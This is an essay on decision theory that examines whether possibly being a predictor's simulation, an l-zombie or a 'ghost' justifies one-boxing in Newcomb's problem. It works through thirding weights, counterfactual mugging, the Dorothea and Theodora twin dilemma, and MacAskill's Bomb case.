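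Identifying yourself with the decision process also removes the question that makes consciousness matter to Neal, which is whether you might be the simulation. In *Would solving logical counterfactuals solve anthropics*, a LessWrong discussion of how decision theory relates to self-locating uncertainty, one contributor treats Sleeping Beauty as a follower of functional decision theory. On this view she is the algorithm, so it makes no sense to ask which version of it she is. She gives heads a probability of 1/2 and does not divide the probability of tails between Monday and Tuesday. For each act, she works out how good the world would be if her algorithm returned that act, and she picks the best. Someone who reasons this way in Newcomb's problem does not assign a probability to being the simulation, so there is no such probability for the simulation's consciousness to affect.

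Another contributor thinks you can know how your choice is linked to a copy's without knowing how much weight to give the copy's well-being. For example, suppose a coin toss decides whether an identical copy of you will exist tomorrow. You might be able to coordinate perfectly with the copy and still not know how much its well-being should count.

### Keeping CDT and widening "you"

Cooper and colleagues keep both CDT and the idea that you might be the copy, but relax the conditions for being one. Neal's calculation of a $499,500 gain from one-boxing requires a conscious simulation. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the same calculation could apply to a perfect predictor that simulated nobody, because its prediction would still be certain to match your choice.

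Now suppose the predictor is right only 75% of the time. It fills the opaque box with probability 0.75 if you take one box and 0.25 if you take both. Judged in advance, the expected payoff is $750,000 for one-boxing and $251,000 for two-boxing ($1,000 + 0.25 × $1,000,000).

To find a causal reason for one-boxing, they imagine that this predictor is the coin-tosser from the first section, who fills the box at random on heads and simulates you on tails. It is always right on tails and right half the time on heads, which makes 75% overall. A halfer is then 1/4 confident of being simulated and a thirder 1/3. If they follow CDT, each expects to gain from taking one box:

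Halfer: 1/4 × $1,000,000 − 3/4 × $1,000 = $249,250

Thirder: 1/3 × $1,000,000 − 2/3 × $1,000 ≈ $332,667

The thirder and the halfer disagree if the visible box holds $400,000. In advance, one-boxing is still worth $750,000 and two-boxing is worth $650,000, so both would plan to take one box. When choosing, the thirder compares 1/3 of $1,000,000 (about $333,000) with 2/3 of $400,000 (about $267,000) and takes one box as planned. The halfer compares $250,000 with $300,000 and takes both boxes. Cooper and colleagues want CDT to allow whatever would have been the best plan, so they build on thirding.

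The same method works for any accuracy R above one half. You imagine that the predictor simulates you with probability 2R − 1 and otherwise tosses a coin. A thirder who follows CDT then takes one box whenever (2R − 1) × $1,000,000 is more than $1,000. This happens when R is above 0.5005, the same threshold EDT gives in the ordinary problem. She acts as a follower of EDT would, but has a causal explanation for her choice.

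But the explanation is odd when there is no coin or simulation. Suppose the predictor is a psychologist who is right three times in four because she is good at reading questionnaires. Under this explanation, you should be 1/3 confident that you are something in her head. That figure comes entirely from how closely her guesses follow people's choices, not from anything she does while guessing.

The method also doesn't require her to reason as you do. Under the paper's definitions, something depends on you if your policy is evidence about its behaviour, whatever the mechanism. So it seems that a smoker who took her own policy as evidence about the arterial lesion would have to give some credence to being the lesion.

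### Dorothea and Theodora

A predictor that is right three times in four is easy to model with one simulation and a coin. Cooper and colleagues test the idea on a harder case, in which identical twins, Dorothea and Theodora, have been caught robbing a bank. Each can cooperate by refusing to testify against the other, or defect by testifying. Theodora will wake twice to make her choice, with a drug wiping her memory in between, and she counts as cooperating only if she does so both times. Dorothea cares only about her own payoff:

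| | Theodora cooperates both times | Theodora defects at least once |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dorothea cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Dorothea defects | 5 | 2 |

Dorothea can leave her choice partly to chance. If she cooperates with probability p, she expects Theodora to cooperate at each awakening with probability

F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

Theodora is the more indecisive twin. She cooperates one time in six when Dorothea is certain to defect, and five times in six when Dorothea is certain to cooperate.

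The formula describes what would happen if Theodora ran three simulations of Dorothea at each awakening and followed the majority's choice with probability 5/6. Over two awakenings, she would run six simulations. Dorothea and the simulations make seven candidates, and thirding gives them equal weight. Dorothea is therefore 1/7 confident that she is Dorothea and 6/7 confident that she is one of the simulations.

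If she is herself, cooperating costs her 2. If she is a simulation, her choice matters only when the other two disagree, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). It then raises Theodora's chance of cooperating at that awakening by 2/3. Dorothea gains 3 from this if Theodora also cooperates at the other awakening, which has probability F(p). The average gain as a simulation is therefore 4F(p) × p(1 − p), and her overall gain from cooperating is

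6/7 × 4F(p) × p(1 − p) − 1/7 × 2.

Cooper and colleagues call a policy ratifiable if someone who expects to follow it has no reason to do anything else. For Dorothea, a mix of cooperation and defection is ratifiable only when the expression above is zero, because only then is she indifferent between the two. That happens at two values of p. Always defecting is also ratifiable.

| Dorothea's chance of cooperating | Average payoff, judged in advance | Ratifiable under CDT |
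| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.08 | Yes |
| 0.36 | 1.68 | Yes |
| 0.88 | 2.19 | Yes |
| 1 | 2.08 | No |

The best policy, cooperating about 88% of the time, and the worst, cooperating about 36% of the time, are both ratifiable. CDT with these beliefs therefore allows Dorothea to do what she would have planned, but doesn't guide her to it. An answer on *Would solving logical counterfactuals solve anthropics* describes the same weakness, comparing such agents to hunters who go after rabbit in a stag hunt with their own copies. Under updateless decision theory, Dorothea would compare whole policies and choose to cooperate about 88% of the time.

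The 6/7 also depends on the number of simulations, which Dorothea can choose. Theodora could run four simulations at each awakening and ignore one of them. Her behaviour would be the same, but Dorothea would now be 8/9 confident of being a simulation. As Cooper and colleagues point out, any case that can be modelled with simulations can be modelled in infinitely many ways, each giving the same ratifiable policies. In Neal's version, by contrast, the number of conscious simulations is a fact about the world, and someone who gets it wrong has a false belief about who she might be.

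### Weighting by influence

In a second version of the story, Dorothea takes a medicine that has a 20% chance of confusing her, in which case she chooses at random. If she would otherwise cooperate with probability p, she now cooperates with probability 0.8p + 0.1. She expects Theodora to have that same probability of cooperating at both awakenings, so the probability that Theodora cooperates at each one is the square root of 0.8p + 0.1. No fixed number of simulations can reproduce this, because polling simulations always gives a polynomial in p, which this square root is not.

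You can get as close as you like by imagining more simulations. Cooper and colleagues also offer a method that needs no simulations, called Generalised Generalised Thirding. In ordinary thirding, you weight each candidate by the number of times you expect it to occur. Here you also multiply by a measure of how strongly the candidate's behaviour responds to small changes in your policy. A candidate that doesn't respond to your policy can get a weight of zero. You also need a rule for translating your act into the candidate's, because choosing to cooperate "as Theodora" may only make Theodora somewhat more likely to cooperate.

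For Dorothea the paper uses a weight of 0.8 for herself, since the medicine leaves her in charge 80% of the time, and 2 for each of Theodora's awakenings. Her credence in being herself is then 0.8/4.8, or 1/6, and her credence in being Theodora is 5/6. As Theodora, cooperating raises the chance that both awakenings cooperate by 0.2, and that is worth 3 to her. As herself, it costs her 2. Her expected gain from cooperating is

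5/6 × 0.2 × 3 − 1/6 × 2 = 1/6,

so she should always cooperate. This is also the best plan, with an average payoff of 2.9, against 2.1 for always defecting. Another method in the same paper makes her 1/3 confident of being herself and 2/3 confident of being Theodora, and it supports cooperation too.

The main theorem covers every case in which the other things' behaviour varies smoothly with your policy. Suppose you gradually shift a policy towards one act and plot its expected payoff, as judged in advance. With these weights, the policy is ratifiable under CDT exactly when the slope at the starting point is zero or negative, whichever act you shift towards. The best plan always meets this condition, because no shift can improve it. Dorothea's 36% also met it in the first version of the story, but only because it sits at the bottom of the payoff curve, where the slope is zero even though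 a shift in either direction would raise the payoff.

The theorem does not extend to behaviour that jumps. For example, a predictor might fill the box only if you are certain to take it alone, and leave it empty if there is any chance you won't. Cooper and colleagues prove that for some problems with such jumps, no reasonable set of beliefs about who you are makes the best plan ratifiable. Beliefs are reasonable in their sense, roughly, if you give no credence to being in situations that never arise and, when the situation includes an exact copy of you, you give some credence to being that copy and expect its act to reflect yours.

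The results also require everyone to randomise separately. If Theodora decides by tossing a coin, her second toss must be independent of her first. Without this condition the results can fail, as in the paper's example of a game where you may pay $1 to take one of two boxes. The predictor has simulated you, and if the simulation took a box, the other one contains $3. If your coin always lands the way the simulation's did, you will never choose the box with the money.

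### Copies that only act alike

Cooper and colleagues distinguish an exact copy, which sees everything you see, from a "decision-theoretic copy", which only acts as you do in all relevant situations. They deliberately treat the two the same way. Their formal description of a decision problem doesn't include what anyone observes.

Cooper and colleagues explain this with a twin dilemma in which the twins wear different coloured shoes, say red and blue. As with the painted rooms, each twin can tell from the colours who she is, but their choices can still match. Ordinary followers of CDT therefore both defect, and end up worse off than if they had both cooperated. CDT can fail to support the best plan whenever the things you think you might be differ from the things whose choices depend on yours. To make the two groups the same, they let you give credence to being the twin in blue shoes while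 you are looking at red ones.

In the paper's framework, your being conscious, like the shoes, makes no difference, because nothing you observe can rule out a candidate whose behaviour depends on yours. Neal, by contrast, takes it as decisive evidence that you are not a zombie simulation.

But a credence that doesn't change when you look at your shoes is not a belief about who you are in any familiar sense. The weights can be chosen in infinitely many ways, and they describe how much of the world changes when your policy changes, so this approach is closer to the policy view than it first appears. It keeps CDT's formula for the value of an act, but the argument relies on that dependence, and the talk of "being" Theodora is mostly a way to keep track of it. The framework also assumes that when Dorothea treats herself as part of Theodora, she still wants what is best for Dorothea, but a conscious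 Theodora might not want that.

### Whether decision theory should take a side

*Would solving logical counterfactuals solve anthropics* records a disagreement about whether decision theory can stay out of arguments about consciousness altogether. A logical counterfactual is a claim about what would have followed if a fixed calculation, such as the one that settles your choice, had come out differently. "Anthropics" here means reasoning about which individual you might be.

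One contributor imagines that you are looking at a very large pile of money, which you were offered only because you are the sort of agent who takes most of it and leaves the rest. Before the offer, you would clearly want to be that sort of agent. Once the money is in front of you, it is harder to leave any behind, unless you suspect that you are in a simulation that will determine whether the real offer is made. You can therefore compare policies from the outside, without asking whether you are in the simulation, or reason from your own position and ask that question explicitly. The contributor had recently become more hopeful about the second approach.

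Another participant objects to using simulations except as an analogy. Functionalism is controversial, and this participant thinks it is cleaner to keep decision theory separate from the question of whether simulations are conscious. The theory would then work with any list of conscious beings, so if your views about consciousness changed, you could change the list and leave the rest of the theory alone.

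Some people would rather merge the question of who you might be with the question of what depends on your decision, and they count it against a decision theory if it keeps the two separate. They doubt that a good theory of choice would refer to a property that a lump of matter could have or lack without anything else changing. What you should do doesn't depend on whether the table is made of wood or metal, and they would like it not to depend on a hidden fact about experience either. They prefer to say that anything whose behaviour depends on your decision in the right way contains you somewhere in its workings or its history. A decision theory already needs an account of dependence, so on this view it needs no further assumptions to say who you might be. Their opponents reply that a theory that keeps the questions separate can accept any list of conscious beings, including the one this view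 gives, so people who hold the merged view can still use it.

The merged view has trouble because things can easily seem to depend on you. Suppose a predictor you trust shows you a box that can only ever print the word "yes", and truthfully tells you that its output will match your answer to some question. You now treat the output as tied to your answer, but it would be absurd to think that you might be the box. Supporters have a good reply, which is that the predictor had to work out your answer before it could pick a matching box, so your reasoning did take place somewhere, though not in the box.

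A stranger case is harder for them. You learn from a reliable source that the direction you are about to turn your head corresponds exactly to the orbit of a particular asteroid, an orbit you have never looked up. Probably someone predicted which way you would turn, then searched for an asteroid whose orbit matched. But the asteroid has now been specified, so when you consider turning left and then right, you expect that same asteroid to have a different orbit in each case, even though its history has nothing to do with you.

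Supporters can deny that the asteroid really depends on your choice, but they then need a narrower idea of dependence that distinguishes real dependence from a correlation someone has arranged. They can't appeal to experience to make this distinction, because their case was meant to work without it.

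## Ghosts and people who are never run

In some puzzles, unlike those involving a zombie simulation or a sheet of notes, the person whose choice matters never exists, because the situation in which she would choose never comes about. If you have a reason to act for the sake of such a situation, a copy may not need experiences or a body to affect what you should do.

### A coin that has already landed

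Counterfactual mugging came up earlier as a case in which you might be a simulation, but the original version, in Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), doesn't mention simulations. As before, the predictor asks you for $100 after a fair coin lands tails. If the coin had landed heads, the predictor would have paid you only if it foresaw that you would hand over the $100 on tails. In this version the payment is $10,000, the predictor never lies, and nothing else depends on your answer.

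Before the toss, a plan to pay is worth

1/2 × $10,000 − 1/2 × $100 = $4,950,

and a plan to refuse is worth nothing. But you hear about the deal only after the toss, when it is too late to make a plan, and paying now simply costs you $100.

Nesov stipulates that the coin lands the same way in nearly every branch of a quantum universe, so you can't hope that it landed heads in another branch and that someone very like you is collecting the money there. Other versions replace the coin with a distant digit of π, so that the predictor asks for money if the digit is odd and may pay you if it is even. If the digit is odd, the situation in which you are paid is impossible, so you can't have a counterpart in it.

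One commenter under *Counterfactual Mugging* defends paying by imagining that the coin lands heads and the predictor says it would have given you $10,000 if it hadn't foreseen your refusal. You would then wish you were someone who pays when asked, and the commenter argues that to be that person, you had better pay when asked. Another commenter replies that the coin has already landed tails and paying can't improve your chances of anything. The policy view is meant to close this gap between a wise disposition and a wise act, but here you know that the disposition has brought you nothing.

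Refusing looks worse if the predictor asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and then gives you $10,000 if you would also have paid had it landed the other way. Everyone disposed to pay gains $9,900, and everyone disposed to refuse gains nothing. Someone can still consistently refuse if the only other possible selves she cares about are those she might be, for all she now knows. She will keep her $100, but she will regret being disposed to refuse.

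Anyone who takes unreal situations into account has to decide which ones to include. A commenter under Nesov's post invents a second predictor, who asks you for nothing and gives you $10,000 if you would have refused to pay the first. Supporters of paying reply that you have met the first predictor and have no reason to believe in the second. If you judge plans as if you didn't yet know which predictor you will meet, the better plan depends on how likely each is. Let p be the probability that you meet the second. A plan to pay is worth (1 − p) × $4,950 and a plan to refuse is worth p × $10,000, so paying is better only when p is below about 0.33.

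Adding a friend called Bill to the thought experiment changes the number of conscious copies without changing anything about the money. Suppose the predictor makes no conscious simulation of you, but Bill makes one if the coin lands heads. The simulation sees the predictor asking for $100, just as if the coin had landed tails. Bill has no money and no influence over the predictor. When you hear the request, you might be the real person after tails or Bill's simulation after heads, and you give each a credence of 1/2.

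If you follow CDT and care only about what the real person gets, you still refuse. Paying costs $100 if you are real and changes nothing if you are Bill's simulation, so you would lose $50 on average. If you follow EDT, you would refuse if Bill weren't involved, since you would know that the coin had landed tails. With Bill involved, you reason that if you are the simulation and pay, the predictor must have foreseen that you would pay, and the real person is getting $10,000. You expect to gain $4,950 from paying, so adding a conscious copy that affects nobody's money changes your decision. Under the policy view, you pay whether or not Bill is involved.

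### Two transparent boxes

Yudkowsky and Soares credit Drescher with a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts the million in the second box only if it predicts that you would take that box alone if you saw it full. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) uses this version to illustrate how your observations should affect your beliefs.

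Suppose you see the million. Followers of CDT and EDT agree that you should take both boxes, because $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000 and your choice is no longer evidence about what the boxes contain. A good predictor will foresee this, so followers of either theory will nearly always find the second box empty. A follower of EDT would even pay for a blindfold, because if she couldn't see the money, she would be back in the ordinary problem, where she takes one box and usually gets rich.

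The agent that Yudkowsky and Soares describe leaves the $1,000 behind even when she can see the million. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, and she would take both boxes if she found the second one empty. She compares two rules for what to do when it is full:

Take one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

Take both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

Yudkowsky and Soares explain why she gives so much weight to an empty box, odd as that seems when she is looking at a full one. Her present thoughts are the procedure she would go through on seeing a full box. The predictor has predicted the result of that procedure, and her brain may or may not carry it out. If the procedure results in taking both boxes, the second box is probably empty, in which case her brain never has these thoughts. So when she imagines taking both, she is mostly imagining a world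 in which nobody has them.

Many people who would take both boxes would still pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker, a puzzle with the same structure. You are dying in the desert, and a driver who is 99% accurate at detecting lies will rescue you only if you will pay her $1,000 once you are safe in the city. By the time you have to pay, you are already safe, just as the million is already in the box. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that we should put little trust in intuitions that depend so much on how a story is told. But the driver has saved your life, and you might pay her out of gratitude. A fairer comparison would be with a machine that feels nothing, gains nothing, and rescues you only if you will burn the $1,000 once you are safe.

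### L-zombies

Benja Fallenstein uses "l-zombie", short for "logical philosophical zombie", to mean a human being who could have existed but doesn't. There is a program that would compute all her thoughts if anyone ran it, but nobody ever does, so she is not conscious. Unlike an ordinary zombie, which has a working brain and lacks only experience, an l-zombie has no brain either.

There may be no l-zombies, because if the universe is infinite, every physically possible brain may exist somewhere. The argument therefore starts from the assumption that the universe is small enough for most possible people never to exist. The question is then how someone who does exist could know that they exist.

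If anyone ran an l-zombie's program, it would compute her saying "I think, therefore I am" by the same steps that lead you to say it. This might suggest that you can't use your own experience to show that you exist. If so, you should conclude that you are almost certainly an l-zombie, since there are far more possible people than real ones. Having observed a universe with simple, orderly laws doesn't help, because many possible people would remember observing the same thing.

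There is a way to avoid this conclusion. Suppose everyone, real or not, reasons from "I think" to "I am". The real people are right, and although the l-zombies are wrong, nobody experiences their mistakes, so every such thought that anyone actually has is true. Their mistakes also do no harm, because l-zombies don't usually affect anything. So it seems you can keep believing that you exist.

This permission no longer holds when an l-zombie's choice affects the real world. Suppose a trustworthy predictor tells you that it tossed a coin with a 1/1000 chance of landing heads, and that the coin landed heads. It offers either to save humanity, by creating a benevolent artificial intelligence, or to destroy humanity. Before the toss, it predicted what you would choose if you heard that the coin had landed heads. If the coin had landed tails, the predictor would have done the opposite of what it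 predicted you would choose.

| What you choose when told "heads" | Coin lands heads (probability 0.001) | Coin lands tails (probability 0.999) | Chance that humanity survives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Save humanity | Humanity survives | The predictor destroys humanity | 0.001 |
| Destroy humanity | The predictor destroys humanity | Humanity survives | 0.999 |

If you conclude from your experience that you exist, you can also conclude that the coin landed heads, and you will naturally choose to save humanity. But if it landed tails, the person who hears "heads" is an l-zombie. She would reason as you do, and the predictor would foresee her answer, so humanity would die. Your decision process is the same mathematical object in both cases, and for that object, hearing "heads" is no evidence of how the coin landed. The better choice for it is destruction.

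You could reach the same answer without l-zombies, because if you had expected to play this game, you would have wanted to bind yourself in advance to choose destruction. To rule out that explanation, suppose the predictor tossed the coin a million years ago and would have turned Alpha Centauri purple if it had landed tails. You have always known that the star isn't purple, so you would never have had a reason to bind yourself. If wanting to bind yourself in advance were the only reason to choose destruction, you should now save humanity. But an l-zombie who hears "heads" also "knows" that the star isn't purple, and her answer still determines what happens after tails. If you can't rule out being her, you should choose destruction here too.

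Fallenstein advises choosing destruction and being deeply sad about it, rather than cheerful that the policy you followed had a 99.9% chance of saving everyone. If the coin landed tails, nobody experiences the cheerfulness, because the person who would feel it is an l-zombie. The only real person who could feel cheerful is the one who has just doomed humanity. A commenter objects that someone who has made the right choice should be happy about it, whichever way the coin landed.

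Here you choose as if you might be an l-zombie, even though you believe that you are not. Choice and belief also differ if a predictor offers either to destroy the world now or to have destroyed it a million years ago, in which case you would never have been born. Destroying it now is the better choice, since people will at least have lived until now. But you wouldn't be glad to learn that a catastrophe lay in the future rather than the past.

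### Programs that nobody runs

Some readers object that an l-zombie can't be wrong about whether she exists, because she never says or thinks anything. She would no longer be an l-zombie if somebody ran her program. Similarly, a calculator that nobody ever switches on never displays 15 as the sum of 6 and 9. One reader traces the mistake to mixing two imaginary worlds. You find out what the l-zombie says by imagining a world in which someone runs her program, but you establish that she is not conscious by imagining a world in which nobody does. Combining the two produces a false statement that nobody makes in either world.

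Another reader replies that π has a googolth digit even though nobody has calculated it, and that a decision procedure has an output in the same sense. You can sometimes learn what a program would do without running it. For example, you might read a few lines of code and see that the program would launch nuclear missiles if someone ran it. Statisticians similarly estimate how much a field would have yielded with a fertiliser that nobody used. The objectors answer that the digits of π don't depend on anyone calculating them, but a program hasn't produced any output unless someone has run it.

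The coin example only requires the program to have an output in the mathematical sense. A real predictor works out that output and saves or destroys humanity accordingly. Choosing destruction is therefore the better policy even if l-zombies never think anything.

But the objection does weaken the claim that you might be an l-zombie. If l-zombies have no thoughts, anyone who is wondering whether she is an l-zombie is not one. In the Alpha Centauri version, you would then know that the coin landed heads, and your only reason to choose destruction would be that it was the better rule before you knew. People who accept the policy view will think that reason is enough, but the story gives others no reason to change their minds unless they think a computation can have a point of view when nobody runs it.

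At least one reader thinks we are all computations that nobody runs. It is surprisingly hard to say what counts as running a program, so this claim may be less extravagant than it sounds. With a contrived enough interpretation, you can match the random motion of the molecules in a cup of tea to the successive states of any program. The LessWrong user haskallcurry thinks l-zombies are a problem for the popular idea that simulations cause consciousness, and takes them as a reason to believe that being an algorithm can't make software conscious. If that is right, Neal's conscious simulations are also impossible, and Neal would tell you to take both boxes.

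### Ghosts

In *Decision Theory but also Ghosts*, another LessWrong user, eva, approaches these puzzles through ghosts. A ghost is the reverse of a zombie because it has experience but no physical existence. Examples include characters in stories, figures inside predictions, and the readers a writer imagines.

The ghosts are meant to replace functional decision theory's explanation of its own advice. eva agrees with most of the advice but dislikes having to reason about contradictions, or to talk as if you could control a past you have already observed. The ghost in a prediction has to do neither, because she chooses before the predictor fills the boxes. As with Neal's simulations, if you might be the ghost, you can follow causal decision theory and still take one box.

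This also works when the boxes are transparent. The ghost sees a full box because the predictor is imagining what you would do if you saw one. So when you see the million, it may not be there yet, and taking only that box may cause the predictor to put it there. eva also adapts the argument for paying in counterfactual mugging, replacing the simulation with a ghost.

A ghost also has to know whose prediction she is in. In a discussion of a similar argument, one reader points out that the predictor may instead leave money only for people who would take both transparent boxes. The ghost would then help the real person by taking both. eva suggests guessing whose prediction you are in and choosing whatever would benefit the real you. This raises the same difficulty as the second predictor in counterfactual mugging, since you need to know which imaginary situations are likely and what depends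 on them.

You can't prove that you are real by pointing to something only you could know. Suppose you have thought of a secret password, "potato", and have never given anyone a clue to it. The ghost in a prediction may have a different password and be just as sure that hers is the right one. If she decides that she must be real and can safely cheat, the predictor will correctly conclude that you would cheat.

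### Whether ghosts need experience

eva says that the existence of ghosts follows from any computational theory of mind, meaning any theory on which having a mind is a matter of carrying out the right computation. The universe seems to be purely computational, so if we have minds, such a theory must be true, and it applies to ghosts as well.

Even if the right computation is enough for a mind, most descriptions of people don't involve that computation. A novelist can write that a character agonised all night without working through any of the character's thoughts. A detailed simulation does compute those thoughts, but it runs on a physical computer or in a physical brain, so the simulated person seems to exist physically too. The ghosts most likely to have experiences therefore seem to be the same as Neal's conscious simulations.

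One commenter accepts that detailed simulations of you contain solid ghosts and that rocks and calculators contain none, but worries about the "wispy" ghosts in between. For example, two chimpanzees fighting over a banana may reason a little like two governments at war. It would be strange to say that the governments are faintly present in the chimpanzees, but the commenter finds no clear cutoff between a faint ghost and none.

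According to eva, you don't need to know how likely you are to be a ghost, as long as the probability isn't zero, because even a faint ghost's choice has real consequences. But with the usual sums of money, a follower of CDT should take one box only if her credence in being the copy is above about 0.1%. To make the probability irrelevant, you would have to give faint ghosts extra weight for their influence, much as Cooper and colleagues weight Dorothea and Theodora. The weights would then no longer measure how likely you were to be a ghost.

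Another commenter thinks the trouble comes from giving ghosts qualia, or felt experience. eva replies that ghosts only need to believe they have qualia, because then your own belief that you have them can't prove that you are real. The commenter answers that nobody can doubt her own qualia in this way, and that without qualia the argument just restates the idea that you should act as if you were choosing the output of a computation. eva agrees that the argument is a version of that idea, but thinks it has a sturdier justification because the agent never has to hold incoherent beliefs.

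The reply abandons the original definition of ghosts, under which they have experiences. If ghosts have none, you could be one only if you can doubt that you have experiences yourself. If you can doubt this, the causal argument for taking one box survives. Otherwise, you know that you are not the ghost, and under CDT you should take both boxes. You could still take one box by adopting the policy view, but the ghost argument was meant to make that unnecessary. The argument therefore supports one-boxing within CDT only if ghosts have experiences or you can doubt that you do.

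An l-zombie has no experience by definition, but her choice still matters because a real predictor responds to it. A ghost's experience doesn't change what the predictor does, but it gives you a reason to think you might be the ghost. In the example of the coin with a 1/1000 chance of landing heads, you should choose destruction whether the predicted figure is an l-zombie or a ghost, but you should feel very differently about it. If she is an l-zombie and you are sure you are not one, then when you hear "heads", you know that the coin landed heads and humanity is about to die. If she is a conscious ghost, she hears "heads" whichever way the coin lands, whereas a real person hears it only if the coin lands heads. Whether you are a halfer or a thirder, you should then be at least 99.8% confident that the coin lands tails and your choice saves everyone. You could be cheerful about that, although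 if you are the ghost, your experience ends when the predictor stops thinking about you.

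## The case against the set-ups, whatever the copies feel

Some critics think the arguments about copies fail regardless of what simulations, l-zombies and ghosts experience, if anything. A few of them think Newcomb's problem itself makes no sense.

### Choosing after the boxes are filled

Newcomb's problem is supposed to be about what you should do when your choice comes too late to affect what is in the boxes. If you may be the simulation, you don't know that your choice comes too late. A critic can therefore accept all of Neal's calculation and still object that it solves a different problem.

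Neal's own conditions support the critic. He requires that participants start deliberating only after the predictor has filled the boxes, and that their evidence about the set-up is strong enough for them to ignore the possibility that they are mistaken. He rejects the story of the philosophy student because it breaks one of his conditions, and he admits that a participant who may be a simulation could be seen as breaking another.

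If such cases don't count, his fallback is to say that Newcomb's problem with nearly perfect predictions is impossible. That would leave only the less accurate, statistical predictors, and CDT already gives the answer he considers right for those.

But the fallback works only if the simulation is conscious. If it would certainly be a zombie, and you can tell you are not one, you know the predictor has already filled the boxes, so a nearly perfect Newcomb problem is possible. The complaint that Neal has changed the puzzle therefore applies if the copies are certainly conscious, but not if they are certainly zombies.

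The best reply to the complaint is that nobody can make you certain you are real just by writing that certainty into the story. If the organisers announce that the boxes are ready, a good simulation receives the same announcement and responds to it in the same way. To give the real participant better evidence, they would have to show her something left out of the simulation, which might then no longer be a good guide to her choice. Anyone who actually faced such a predictor would also still have to take one box or two, whatever philosophers called her situation. But the critic is right that the simulation argument doesn't settle what you should do when you know you are real, which is the case two-boxers have always had in mind.

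### A bomb in plain view

In "Bomb", a case from the philosopher William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), you do seem to know everything you need. You face two open boxes and must take one. Left contains a live bomb, and if you take it you will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, ran a simulation of you to see which box you would take. She put a bomb in Left if she predicted that you would take Right, and otherwise left it empty. Her error rate was one in a trillion trillion. She left a note explaining that she predicted you would take Right, so there is a bomb in Left. You are the last person in the universe, you have a happy life, and nobody will ever predict your actions again.

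Followers of CDT and EDT pay the $100. According to MacAskill, under functional decision theory you should take Left, because if your decision process had produced that answer, the simulation would have produced it too, and there would be no bomb. In his view, this violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which he thinks any decision theory should respect. Under this principle, if you are certain what situation you are in and what each act will bring you, you should choose the act that brings you the most.

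Judged in advance, taking Left is the better rule. Let V be the sum of money that would be as bad to lose as your life. Taking Left costs you V once in 10²⁴ cases, and taking Right costs you $100 practically every time, so Left is better whenever

V × 10⁻²⁴ < $100,

which means any V below $10²⁶. Abram Demski, who defends updateless decision theory in the comments, compares MacAskill to a gambler who takes a bet at excellent odds, loses, and complains that the bet no longer looks rational. Another reader compares him to someone who calls the victims of a plane crash foolish for boarding.

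These comparisons leave out that you can still take Right, whereas the gambler can't withdraw his bet and the passengers can't get off the plane. You are more like a passenger who sees before boarding that the wing is on fire. A stronger reply is that Guaranteed Payoffs also forbids paying the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker once you are safe in the city. People who would pay her have to give up the principle or say, as MacAskill does, that it may be best to be someone who pays even though paying is a mistake.

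One reader suspects that the bomb distorts people's judgement, since many of us wouldn't press a button that paid $100 and carried a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning to death. The reader suggests replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and making the predictor less reliable. If the predictor is wrong 1% of the time, the rule of taking Left costs $10 on average and the rule of taking Right costs $100. But once you can see that the fine is in Left, taking Left costs $1,000 and taking Right still costs $100. The two sides disagree about this version too, but neither answer seems insane.

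You might also doubt what you have been told about the predictor. You are far more likely to have been misinformed than to have met a mistake that happens once in a trillion trillion predictions. Suppose there is a one in a million chance that the predictor puts a bomb in Left whatever she foresees. Then, for anyone whose V is above $100 million, Right is the better choice on both the policy view and CDT. MacAskill's objection works only if you have no such doubts.

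*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) treats cases like Bomb as a matter of cooperating with your past self, rather than as a question for decision theory. The recommendations are supposed to stay the same in practice. If this is a good reason to take Left, it is equally good whether or not the simulation is conscious.

### Whether the bomb is really there

MacAskill doesn't specify what the simulation sees, and a commenter under his post points out that this matters. If the predictor shows the simulation an empty left box, it will take Left, which is free and harmless. So if you see a bomb, you can infer that the predictor has made a mistake and that you are real. Even under the policy view you should take Right, because the prediction never depended on how you respond to a bomb.

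If the simulation also sees the bomb and reads the note, seeing the bomb doesn't by itself tell you whether you are the simulation or the real participant. How likely you are to be the simulation depends on what you are disposed to do, though another commenter says you almost certainly are. If you are disposed to take Right, the simulation takes Right, the predictor plants the bomb, and the real participant sees it too. Both see a bomb, so your credence in being real should be about 1/2. If you are disposed to take Left, the real participant almost never sees a bomb, so when you see one you are almost certainly the simulation.

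This gives a follower of CDT two stable choices, provided she wants the real participant to do well:

- Suppose she expects both of them to take Right. If she is the simulation, taking Left would save the real participant $100. If she is real, it would kill her. At even odds, she should take Right.
- Suppose she expects both of them to take Left. If she is the simulation and takes Right, the predictor will plant a bomb, and the real participant will take it and die. She is almost certainly the simulation, so she should take Left.

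If she picks the stable choice with the higher expected payoff, as Neal does elsewhere, she takes Left despite the bomb in front of her. So CDT recommends Right without qualification only if she knows that she is real or cares only about herself. If she cares only about herself, she can ignore the possibility that she is the simulation, because the simulation will end no matter what she does.

A conscious simulation that had read the same note would be as certain of the outcome as you are, and it would be wrong. This is a problem for MacAskill if he insists that you are certain, as he does when he applies his principle. Bomb is therefore a better objection if the simulation certainly feels nothing. If you can also tell that you feel something, you know that the bomb is real. You should then pay the $100 according to CDT, but still take Left according to the policy view.

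### Blackmailers and fathers

Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, has objections that don't require a simulation. In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), he supposes that a blackmailer has discovered an indiscretion that would ruin you, and will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. She predicts extremely well, but not perfectly, who will pay, and you know you will never face a similar situation again. Under functional decision theory, you should refuse, because people who refuse seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz replies that you are already being blackmailed and can no longer choose to avoid it. He admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

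In his other case, you are deciding whether to have a child. You know that having one would make you miserable, but you would rather exist and be miserable than not exist. You have reason to think your father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, he would probably have had none, and you wouldn't exist. So the theory recommends having a child, even though it would make you miserable.

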